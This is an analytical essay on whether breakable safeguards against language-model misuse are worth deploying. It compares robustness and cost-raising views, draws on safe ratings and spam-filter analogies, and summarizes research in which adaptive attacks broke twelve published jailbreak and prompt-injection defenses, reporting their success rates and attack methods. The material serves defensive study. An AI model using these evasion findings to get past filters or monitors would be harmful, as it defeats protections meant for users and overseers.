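# Whether partial and breakable defenses are worth deploying against language-model misuse

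## The two positions and the terms they use

A large language model is a computer program that answers written requests with text, code and, in many products, images or actions on a computer. Misuse is the deliberate use of such a model to cause harm, which excludes harm caused by accident. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the U.S. government's AI Safety Institute, gives examples that include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of real people who did not consent.

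A safeguard is any measure that aims to stop a model from helping with misuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more and more systems combine safety training with filters and monitors, yet attackers still succeed at a high rate. Two schools of thought disagree about what to make of this. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the field that studies how to fool AI systems on purpose, tend to hold the robustness view, that a defense (their word for a protective method published in a paper) has failed once an attacker who adapts to it gets past it. Security practitioners tend to hold the cost-raising view, that a safeguard is valuable if it makes misuse more expensive, slower or rarer, even if somebody can beat it.

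### What the safeguards do

In refusal training, the developer trains the model further until it declines harmful requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that models trained this way often comply when someone reframes the request or adds text around it.

A classifier is a smaller, separate model that screens requests, answers or both, and blocks those it flags as harmful. It can miss harmful content and block harmless content. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks or diverts is a false positive, and developers accept some of these on purpose. Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" for its Claude Fable 5 model. Anthropic sets the classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the threshold reaches only innocuous material. A fallback reduces the effect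 on users by sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

In monitoring, staff and automated reviewers search past conversations for patterns of abuse or new tricks. This requires keeping the conversations, which Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives as the reason for holding Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. The company admits that this policy puts it at some disadvantage with customers.

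Account bans remove the user without changing the model. A ban does little if the person can easily open a new account, so *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) pairs bans with identity checks and, in the worst cases, reports to the police. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), limits the term "safeguard" to technical interventions by developers. That definition would exclude bans and identity checks, although they serve the same purpose.

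### Jailbreaks, and an enemy who knows the system

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few specific behaviors. A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that unblocks a whole category of harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more strictly, as a procedure that turns any question into a prompt whose answer matches what an unrestricted model would give. The procedure must be automatic or trivial for a person to carry out.

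Universal jailbreaks are serious because they can be reused. The person who finds one may be a hobbyist who means no harm, but once he posts it, misusing the model takes no more skill than copying and pasting.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defense it faces. Cryptographers have long assumed that attackers will have this knowledge. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must not depend on secrecy and should survive falling into enemy hands. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, shortened it to "the enemy knows the system".

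The principle carries over to language models, except that a classifier has no equivalent of a cipher's key, a small secret that its owner can change at will. Somebody who knows roughly how the classifier works can keep trying phrasings until one passes.

### The robustness view

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, state the position about as firmly as anyone in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They argue that a defense should be judged against the strongest possible attacker, one who adapts to its design and has no artificial limit on computing power. They deliberately consider only whether a defense can be broken, not how hard it is to break. A defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours therefore fails, because that is far less computation than the infeasible amount needed to break a good cipher. By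 this standard they broke twelve published defenses, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

One reason for the strictness is that attackers choose their next attempt after seeing the defense, so a good score against last year's prompts gives "a false sense of security", in the paper's phrase. Another is that one person can find a jailbreak and share it with many others, so the average user's failure to find one is weak evidence that the defense works. Some harms are also serious enough that even one successful attack is unacceptable.

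Nasr and colleagues write about testing and don't propose a rule for releasing models, but their argument implies one for a developer whose safeguard stops most people. The developer would keep the safeguard if it costs little to run, but give it no weight in deciding whether to release the model. If the model would be too dangerous without the safeguard, the developer would treat it as too dangerous with the safeguard, and would withhold the model, remove the dangerous capability, or restrict access to people whose identity and purpose it has checked.

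### The cost-raising view

The opposing case rests on the premise that vulnerabilities will always exist. In *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, a brief from the American policy group ARI, Ben Hayum concludes that defenders should try to deter attackers by making attacks harder, more expensive or riskier. He gives the example of a burglar, who can easily break one window but has to contend with cameras, alarms and the police if he does it repeatedly. Most people who would misuse a model likewise have limited patience and money, and something to lose.

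Anthropic's policy follows the same reasoning. In its statement on Fable 5, the company acknowledges that perfect resistance to jailbreaks does not appear possible today. It therefore tries to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and relies on monitoring to catch the ones that work.

The two views judge a pair of findings from UK AISI differently. By December 2025 its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models that came out six months apart. Both models failed on the robustness view, but the later one was far better on the cost-raising view. The first finding is also dated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the testing organization FAR.AI, reported two models that held against every attack it ran, with no universal jailbreak below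 an estimated $14,000. That result would not persuade a strict reader of Kerckhoffs, because a test with a spending limit cannot show what an attacker with more money would find.

A developer who takes the cost-raising view deploys a safeguard that stops most people and adds others behind it. The developer then estimates the cost to break, meaning the money, time or skill needed to find a working jailbreak. If that cost exceeds what most attackers stand to gain, the safeguard is working as intended. The developer then watches for successful breaks and patches them.

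The weak point in this advice is its estimate of how much layering helps. ARI's brief calculates that five layers, each blocking 90% of attacks, let through only 0.001%. The brief acknowledges that this assumes the layers are independent. If the attacks that beat one layer beat all five, 10% get through, ten thousand times as many. Real stacks fall somewhere in between. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several guardrails in combination.

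They also concede that filters are a useful but limited component that can block "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks." The two camps agree on more of the facts than their slogans suggest. Much of the remaining dispute is about who the attackers are and how much damage each can do.

### Four groups of misusers

The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to consider how many malicious actors may exist, what motivates them, and how much harm they could cause. There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are adequate, so *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, proposes judging them against different kinds of threat actor. Four rough groups are enough to show why these differences matter. Nobody has counted the people in any group, so the entries below are order-of-magnitude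 estimates at best.

| Group | Typical aim | Number | Persistence | Harm from one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual abusers | A fake nude of a classmate, harassment | Very large | Minutes, often one or two tries | Small in the aggregate, grave for the victim |
| Opportunistic criminals | Fraud, extortion, simple malware | Large | Hours or days, while it pays | Moderate, and repeatable |
| Skilled or state-backed operators | Espionage, intrusion into networks | Small | Months, with staff and a budget | Large |
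| People seeking mass casualties | A biological or chemical attack | Very small | Possibly years | Catastrophic |

Persistence matters because most safeguards work by using up an attacker's time. It is separate from skill, since somebody who wants to kill thousands may know very little biology. Clymer and colleagues consider an attacker of this kind, a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

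### What a safeguard is worth

The groups make it possible to write down what a safeguard achieves:

Net benefit = sum over groups of (number of attackers × harm per success beyond what other tools allow × fall in the success rate) − cost to legitimate users − running cost − harm from false assurance

The phrase "beyond what other tools allow" refers to uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks illustrates uplift with Log4Shell, a critical software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that had let a model find the flaw then would rate as severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak rates zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The formula accounts in the same way for displacement, in which an attacker stopped at one model moves to another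 model or tool. If the other tool is just as good, blocking him prevents nothing.

The fall in the success rate needs some account of how a beatable safeguard lowers it at all. Clymer and colleagues supply one for novices on a single path to large-scale harm. They write the yearly risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts, D the damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to work. The uplift from a safeguarded model is R with the model minus R without it. Safeguards act through p(t). If making r requests takes r/Q days on an open model, it takes r/Q + E(r) days when the attacker must also spend E(r) days evading safeguards. Suppose evasion adds 30 days to a 40-day project. The chance of success that used to come on day 40 now comes on day 70, and everyone who would have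 given up in between is out.

In the same equation, a universal jailbreak that anyone can download removes this protection by taking E(r) close to zero for everybody at once. In one simulation with example settings, risk crossed the developer's limit about three months after such a jailbreak, because attempts are slow. That delay leaves time to patch the safeguard or withdraw the model. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say it is hard to apply where a few requests are enough to do serious harm.

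A worked example with invented numbers shows how the groups interact. In it, everyone would succeed without the safeguard, and the harm figures already exclude harm that other tools would allow. It omits skilled operators to keep the calculation short.

| Group | Attackers | Harm per success | Still succeed | Harm without safeguard | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual abusers | 10,000 | 1 | 5% | 10,000 | 9,500 |
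| Opportunistic criminals | 100 | 50 | 60% | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| One determined attacker seeking mass casualties | 1 | 1,000,000 | 95% | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | 10,101 | | | 1,015,000 | 61,500 |

The safeguard stops about 94% of attackers but only about 6% of the harm. A company could truthfully advertise the 94% figure. Without the determined attacker, the same safeguard, with the same failures, would stop 11,500 of 15,000, or about 77% of the harm.

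Cutting the determined attacker's chance of success by five percentage points would prevent 50,000 units of harm, more than four times as much as the safeguard prevents among the other 10,100 people together. Any cut larger than 1.15 points would prevent more harm than the safeguard does among all of them. This is the best argument for the cost-raising view in the case where the robustness view looks strongest, but it depends on a cut that developers can't measure. They can estimate from tests and usage logs how often casual abusers succeed, but no experiment can distinguish a 95% chance from a 100% chance for one person who may not exist. If the true cut is zero, the safeguard prevents about 1% of the total harm.

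Whether the safeguard justifies its harm to legitimate users can also depend on that one uncertain number. If false positives harm a million legitimate users by 0.02 units each, the total harm is 20,000 units. The safeguard is still well worth having if it achieves the five-point cut, but otherwise it does more harm than good.

False assurance is confidence in a safeguard beyond what the evidence supports, which leads people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. In the example, it could outweigh everything else. The 61,500 figure is right if the developer would have released the model anyway. But if the developer released it only because 94% of attackers failed in a test, the right comparison is with no release, and the safeguard has helped cause the 953,500 units of harm that still get through.

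## How security practice values protections that can be beaten

Security practitioners bought and sold protections that can be beaten long before language models existed. Burglary-resistant safes are the clearest example, because manufacturers advertise how many minutes a safe should resist a break-in.

### Safes rated in minutes

No safe is impenetrable. In *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (2004), the security researcher Matt Blaze explains that the trade compares safes by how long a break-in should take, what equipment it requires and what evidence it leaves.

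In the United States, many of the ratings come from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing organization. A safe with UL's TL-15 rating has withstood 15 minutes of attack by two skilled testers with drills, grinding points and pressure devices. According to American Security's *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, the safe fails if the testers open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole, which most people would struggle to fit a hand through. Only the time a tool is working on the safe counts. A TL-30 safe must last 30 minutes.

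Those minutes apply to only part of the safe. For both classes, UL (2009) specifies an attack on the door and front face, and the rating covers the body only if it has the suffix X6. Separately, Blaze writes that most commercial safes have combination locks that anyone familiar with the technique can open by working the dial and observing how it responds, which requires no drill and leaves no trace.

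A safe that testers open in 15 minutes will probably take a real burglar longer, because testers have good conditions and the best tools. Blaze gives the example of a class of U.S. government container that is rated at zero minutes against force but may take an hour or more to open in the field. However, somebody may invent a better tool after the test, which would shorten the time. Blaze therefore treats ratings as rough guidelines, useful mainly for comparing one safe with another.

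A delay of fifteen or thirty minutes helps only if somebody comes within that time. A burglar with an empty building from Friday evening to Monday morning has about 60 hours. An alarm alerts guards or police, and the safe keeps the burglar busy until they arrive. The delay a buyer needs also depends on what is inside the safe. NAVFAC, the U.S. Navy's engineering command, lists a TL-15 safe for cash above $7,500 and a TL-30 safe for cash above $50,000.

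*Cyberspace Underwriters Laboratories* (Tan, 1999) argued that computer security ratings had little to do with reality and suggested copying UL's system for safes and alarms. The expert hours that UK AISI records before a jailbreak succeeds come close to such a rating. Like UL's ratings, they describe one team's attempt with the techniques available at the time. They also matter most if monitoring serves as the alarm and someone suspends the account before the attacker gets what he wants.

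### Limits on guessing, and spam filters

Many websites lock an account after a handful of wrong passwords. This does not stop an attacker who tries a few popular passwords on many accounts. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research estimate the damage in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). About 2% of accounts in one large dataset use one of the ten most common passwords, so trying all ten on a million accounts would open about 20,000 of them. The limit protects the other 980,000, where a program could otherwise keep guessing indefinitely.

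A thief who gets into an account still has to get the money out. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Herley explains that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore need accomplices, often unwitting, to pass the money on by irreversible means, and these accomplices are harder to find than passwords. As a result, stolen credentials sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar. The guessing limit is one of several obstacles between the thief and the money.

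Spam filters sometimes block wanted email and sometimes let spam through, and their designers choose which mistake to prefer. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, note that losing an important email is worse than receiving an unwanted one, and that designers set their filters accordingly. They also praise a filter that other researchers built against deliberate misspellings. It still made errors, and years later nobody had built a perfect filter, but it was worth building because misspellings were a common trick among spammers at the time.

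A spam filter that misses some messages can still badly hurt spammers, because their margins are thin. Herley cites an estimate that the world's spammers together earn tens of millions of dollars a year. The owners of a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently made $2.7 million. A filter that catches nine messages in ten cuts a spammer's income by about 90% without reducing his costs.

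### Why most weaknesses go unused

Florêncio and Herley cite a survey that found 90% of people reuse passwords across accounts, yet estimates put the share of users who lose control of an account each year below 5%. If every careless user had an attacker looking for their weakest point, far more would lose accounts. They argue that most people have no such attacker, because internet users greatly outnumber criminals, and a criminal who wants money attacks thousands or millions of people at once and needs the campaign as a whole to make a profit.

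In slightly simplified notation, an attack is profitable only if

(1 − S) × Σ pᵢGᵢ > C(N)

where N is the number of people attacked, pᵢ the chance that person i falls for the attack, Gᵢ what the attacker gains if so, C(N) the cost of attacking all N people, and S the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud anyway. The sum runs over everybody, so the precautions of the careful reduce the return on attacking the careless. A lone attacker with a single target would instead look for that person's weakest link.

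The paper's example is a dog's name used as a bank password. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of a million people use their dog's name, and that an attacker can find the name online for 5% of those. That gives him 500 accounts. If the banks stop four thefts in five and each remaining one yields $1,000, he collects $100,000. But he can't tell in advance who uses a dog's name, so he has to research all million people. At 25 cents each, he spends $250,000 and loses money. A sensible criminal therefore doesn't try, and the 500 people with weak passwords aren't robbed.

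Their safety is fragile, however. If the cost of research falls below ten cents a person, the attack becomes profitable and all 500 are exposed at once. Software that looks up pets' names automatically, possibly a language model, could bring the cost down that far.

The argument also depends on attackers not being able to identify good targets easily. Herley calculates that if one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, he must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. Very rich people show such signs, so the argument applies less to them.

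Florêncio and Herley also exclude attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or a desire for fame, and anyone who is after one particular person. They exclude "advanced persistent threats" as well, the security industry's term for patient, well-funded intruders.

Finally, the attacker must be unable to spread his costs over many victims. Herley distinguishes scalable attacks, in which doubling the number of targets adds very little cost, from attacks that take effort for each victim. A fraudulent email sent to everybody is scalable, while a letter based on research into the recipient is not. Ordinary users face scalable attacks all the time. Herley says the old advice to block every possible attack applies again when the attacker's gain is unlimited or his cost is zero.

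Opportunistic criminals fit this model best of the four groups of misusers. A student who wants a fake nude of a classmate has already chosen his victim and isn't looking for profit, so the argument for a beatable safeguard has to be that he may be too impatient to get around it. Someone who wants to commit mass killing comes close to Herley's case of unlimited gain, although his budget is still limited.

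### Realistic attackers in machine learning

Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain and Princeton applied this kind of reasoning to adversarial machine learning. Much of the field was then studying image changes that a person would hardly notice but that make a classifier mislabel the image. Researchers often justified the work with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that knocking the sign over is much easier, takes no knowledge of machine learning, and works every time. They looked for a real product that an attacker could beat only with an unnoticeable change and found no compelling example.

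Companies often deploy malware detectors that they assume a motivated attacker can fool, and use them where attackers have little financial reason to try. Whether a defense is worth the loss in ordinary accuracy depends on how often attackers are present. In a comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce from other researchers, one hardened image classifier was preferable to an unprotected one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

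But a realistic attacker can also be stronger than the one a defense was built to stop. Gilmer and colleagues tested a defense for recognizing handwritten digits that nobody had broken while keeping to the limit it was designed for, a cap on the change to each pixel. Other researchers had already beaten it with small changes of a different kind. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the cap and changed the background of the images as much as they liked, which reduced the defense's robustness to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at random also worked, after a median of six attempts and without any knowledge of the model. Someone writing a jailbreak is similarly free to use any prompt that works.

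*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) presents evidence from industry, including three real-world case studies. Many academic attacks depend on gradients, which are calculated from a model's internals and show which small change to an input would change the output most. The paper's website includes 100 phishing pages (fake websites that trick people into giving up passwords) labeled as evasive, and the entries to a 2021 anti-phishing contest. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that practitioners have therefore not prioritized defenses against sophisticated attacks. They want researchers to take the attacker's costs into account.

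*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects intruders in network traffic. Citing Apruzzese and others, it still reports no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to escape detection.

This is decent evidence about the attackers whom companies catch, but weaker evidence about the rest, because investigators are least likely to recover the methods of intruders who evade detection by subtle means. Attackers can also succeed without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes one who makes changes at random and keeps whichever works best. If simple tactics get past classifiers in commercial use, it makes sense to block those tactics first, but it doesn't follow that the classifiers are good enough.

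### A jailbreak can be copied

A burglar who knows how to open a certain safe still has to get into the building, bring the tools and put in the time, and he gets the contents of only one safe. Someone who copies a universal jailbreak from a forum avoids nearly all of this. If a jailbreak costs $10,000 to find and a thousand people use it, the average cost is $10 per person, and 999 of them may pay nothing. Hours of resistance are a useful measure for safes, but for a model they measure only the time the first person needs to break it.

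Copying also removes the protection that Florêncio and Herley found in crowds, where careless people escape attack because their weaknesses differ and an attacker can't easily find out who has which. Users of a language model all face much the same safeguards, so a weakness that one user finds can be used by the others.

Spam filters hold up best in the comparison, provided their operators keep updating them. Spammers copy too, and one campaign that Florêncio and Herley mention went to 350 million people. But a message sent that widely also reaches the people who run the filters. Gilmer and colleagues explain that a defender who moves after the attacker has a significant advantage because he can train on what the attacker actually sends. Likewise, ARI describes security teams that watch public forums and dark-web markets for new jailbreaks so that others can patch the safeguards.

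A study in the same collection as Florêncio and Herley gives some evidence of how this race turns out for ordinary software. Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra used security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company to compare flaws that their discoverers published at once with flaws first reported privately. Attacks on the flaws published at once spread sooner and reached slightly more of the possible targets, but their total volume was slightly lower. The lower volume fits Ransbotham and Mitra's argument that publication makes defenders hurry.

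Fixing safeguards quickly helps against misuse that takes many attempts or goes on for months, such as fraud. It does little to stop someone who finds a jailbreak, tells nobody and needs only a few answers. It also requires the developer to be able to change the safeguards, which is no longer possible once anyone can download the model and run it themselves.

Limits on guessing partly carry over to language models. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might ban a user the first time he uploads a forbidden image, so that he gets very few chances to learn what passes. Account bans can similarly limit the attempts of someone searching for a jailbreak, if he can't easily open new accounts. They don't stop someone who starts with a working jailbreak, just as a guessing limit doesn't stop a thief who knows the password.

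The safe trade has long relied on secret designs, although they don't stay secret. Blaze describes a classic manual that advised readers to destroy it once they had learned its techniques, and Schneier (2005) reported in *Safecracking* that Blaze's own paper infuriated locksmiths. Secrecy does give safes some protection. Many contain relockers, devices that hold the bolts shut if drilling or a heavy blow sets them off, and Blaze thinks their main value is against novices who don't know about them. An expert can predict where they are in a mass-produced safe. Some expensive safes therefore have relockers in random positions, so that a burglar who has studied one safe still doesn't know where to drill the next. A language model with one set of filters for everybody is like the mass-produced safe, because once somebody posts a prompt that gets through, novices can use it without even knowing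 that the filters exist.

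## Twelve published defenses broken by adaptive attackers

Researchers who hold the robustness view have watched published defenses fail for about a decade. The early defenses were meant to protect image classifiers against barely noticeable changes to a picture.

### Image classifiers, 2018 to 2024

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, retested nine defenses that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. The designers had all claimed that their defenses would withstand an attacker with full access to the model. The standard attack uses gradients to change a picture in many small steps until the model misclassifies it. Seven of the nine defenses disrupted the gradients, for example by adding randomness, so the attack could not follow them reliably. But the misleading pictures still existed, and Athalye and colleagues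 found them by working around the disruption. They beat six of the seven defenses completely and the other partly.

Adversarial training, in which designers attack the classifier throughout its training and teach it the right answers, held up best. In the retest, a classifier trained this way still got 47% of pictures right under attack, compared with 95% for an ordinary classifier that isn't under attack.

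Designers responded by testing more carefully. Almost none used adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then broke all thirteen of the recent defenses they selected. Many designers had reused an attack written for another defense without adapting it to their own. One defense, an addition to adversarial training, had a reported accuracy of 50% under attack. A better attack cut that to 0.16%, so the addition had made the classifier weaker than adversarial training alone.

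Carlini (2024) examined a later defense, accepted at a major security conference, whose designers reported over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits even when an attacker could change every pixel by up to half the range between black and white. Such an attacker can turn every image the same uniform gray, so no classifier can identify the ten digits correctly more than about 10% of the time.

Language models make this harder, according to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Position*. Research on image attacks usually caps the size of the change, and a wrong label is easy to recognize. A jailbreak can be any text at all, and whether the answer is harmful is a subjective judgment that researchers often leave to another model. If that model resembles the filter under test, the filter can score almost perfectly while both miss the same harmful answers.

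### How the twelve defenses were chosen and attacked

Nasr and colleagues brought the lessons from images to language models, in a paper from October 2025 that they then published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Their twelve defenses fall into four families:

- Prompting defenses add instructions to the model's input. One of them, Spotlighting, marks the text that comes from untrusted sources and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it.
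- Training defenses, such as Circuit Breakers and MetaSecAlign, teach the model to resist known attacks.
- Filters, such as PromptGuard and PIGuard, are classifiers that look for attacks in what the model reads.
- Secret-knowledge defenses rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same actions again, something other than the user must have asked for them.

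Only two of the twelve, Circuit Breakers and a prompting defense named RPO, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection, in which a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in a web page, email or calendar entry that the model will read while working for that user.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker, and for each defense chose the ones they thought most likely to succeed. One used gradients. Another was a language model trained with rewards for successful attacks. A third used a language model to rewrite earlier attempts and keep the promising ones. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. All four learned from the defended system's responses, which an attacker with a fixed list of prompts can't do.

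Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which a model handles email, chat and travel bookings. The search program had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 scenarios. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because attack programs sometimes find inputs that the automatic scorer wrongly counts as breaking the defense.

### What happened to the success rates

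The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker gets what he wants. The table compares a standard AgentDojo attack, which is fixed in advance, with the adaptive search. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the model completes.

| Setup | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median attempts to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defense | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
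| with Spotlighting (prompting) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| with PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| with PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| with MELON (secret knowledge) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defense | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| MetaSecAlign (Llama 3.3 70B after training) | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

The median leaves out scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so it understates the effort for PIGuard in particular.

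The two jailbreak defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, did no better. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, reads their original attack success rates off the paper's chart as 0% and 8%. Nasr and colleagues raised them to 98% and 100%. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler had separately reached 100% on both published Circuit Breakers models with only three changes to the attack that the defense's designers had used. Schwinn and Geisler's attack alters the model's internal representation of the text, so it works only for someone running the model on their own computer.

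On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack against MELON succeeded in 76% of cases without knowledge of the defense and in 95% with full knowledge of it. Keeping the design secret would have lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points.

Other researchers have since confirmed that defenses do worse against adaptive attacks than fixed ones, although adaptive attacks succeeded less often in their tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign all looked strong against fixed attacks on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, but that adaptive attacks on this group of defenses succeeded up to 50% of the time.

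Fixed tests can rank a weaker defense above a stronger one. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two ways of training OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to resist attack. The one that did better on fixed tests let through 57% of adaptive attacks, while the other let through 37%.

### People against programs

Contestants beat every challenge in the human contest. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search program also tried, while the program succeeded in 69% of them.

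Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the human contestants. It compares a crowd of up to several hundred with a single run of a program, and more runs would probably have raised the program's score. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two. The safer conclusion is that a developer who tests only with programs will miss attacks that a crowd would find.

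The contest also measured how often a single submission worked, which matters more to the view that defenses are worthwhile if they make attacks harder. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. Nasr and colleagues warn against using the average contestant as a yardstick, because many were inexperienced and some submitted the same thing over and over. They are right if the question is whether a defense is robust. But many real misusers are also inexperienced and try the same thing repeatedly, and a safeguard that cuts their success rate by a factor of 28 makes misuse noticeably harder for them.

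Other results from the same contest are reason to be cautious about that figure. On GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, MELON did not lower the success rate, which was 1.9% without it and 2.4% with it. Submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it on five of six models, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter is unlikely to help attackers that much, so the people who attacked the two versions probably differed in skill or practice. If so, some of MELON's apparent benefit may also be due to chance.

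### Not robust and not useful

Nasr and colleagues argue that one successful adaptive attack shows that a defense isn't robust, but no number of failed attacks can show that it is, because an attack nobody thought of may still succeed. Athalye and colleagues had made the same observation about images, that a defender has to rule out every attack because an attacker needs only one that works.

The standard for calling a defense broken depends on the field. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini (2019) credits David Evans with a comparison of three fields. Cryptographers design a cipher so that an attack has about a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of success, and they consider it broken if someone raises that to 1 in 2¹²⁷. For computer systems, the target is about one in four billion, and a system is broken at one in a million. In machine learning,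 a defense that stopped half of attacks passed for a good one, and people called it broken only when every attack succeeded. The robustness view was therefore fairly lenient toward machine learning by the standards of other kinds of security.

Whether a defense is useful is a different question, which depends on the costs and benefits added up in the first section. Tramèr and colleagues made this distinction after beating thirteen defenses. They wrote that they didn't wish to claim the techniques "hold no merit whatsoever", but they also found that most of the thirteen didn't give even partial extra protection.

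In the table, Spotlighting is neither robust nor useful, at least on Gemini 2.5 Pro, because attack success rates are almost the same as with no defense. PIGuard isn't robust either, but it does help. With it, 29% of the scenarios withstood 800 adaptive attempts, and the fixed attack's success rate fell from 30% to zero. Results were similar on the *AutoDojo* (2026) benchmark, whose attacker has a smaller budget. Its attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defense and 28.0% with PIGuard.

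PIGuard, however, cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Few companies would accept that loss to stop 29% of determined attackers. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the protection would survive if someone adjusted the filter until its false positives were tolerable. The model trained with MetaSecAlign completed more ordinary tasks than the original, but the training protected only 4% of scenarios against the adaptive search.

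The paper concedes that filters block some unsophisticated attackers, though it offers this as a judgment and doesn't measure it. If such attackers are numerous and cause real harm, a filter that stops them is worth having, which is most of what the cost-raising view claims.

The fixed tests that the paper criticizes may be the best evidence of how well a defense stops attackers who copy prompts from forums. An attacker who copies last year's prompt behaves much like a fixed test, so PIGuard's 0% is accurate against him. But he will copy this year's prompt as soon as someone posts it. A fixed test is therefore a reasonable measure of protection against copiers on the day of the test, and it becomes less accurate every week unless the developer keeps adding new attacks.

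### An attacker with unlimited resources

The paper assumes that the attacker has plenty of computing power, which suits research. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of testing guidelines from 2019, gives several reasons to study attacks. One is to see how far machines still fall short of human perception, and the computing power an attack needs doesn't matter for that purpose.

A company deciding whether to deploy a safeguard needs to know how much it would cost to break, and the paper has little information about that. Nasr and colleagues dismiss a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors as inadequate security, but the day is an illustration, and they don't claim that any of the twelve breaks took that long. They report numbers of attempts, which don't measure the skilled work of fitting an attack to a defense. Measuring cost directly takes a different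 kind of test, such as one that puts a price on each break-in.

The attacks were also easier in these experiments than they would be against a monitored product. An attacker could try 800 times without losing his account. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the filters, their program also received the filter's confidence score, which shows whether an attacker is getting closer to succeeding. Few products would show that score to a customer, but hiding it wouldn't have saved these defenses, because the contestants had less information and still beat every defense they faced. Suspending an account after 20 suspicious attempts might have helped somewhat, since the search took a median of 46 attempts to get past PIGuard, though only 20 to get past MELON. It would barely slow an attacker with many accounts.

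Given the paper's results, a patient, competent attacker who is willing to spend money will probably get past any of these twelve defenses, however well they did in their designers' own tests. A deployer who can't tolerate even one successful attack shouldn't rely on them.

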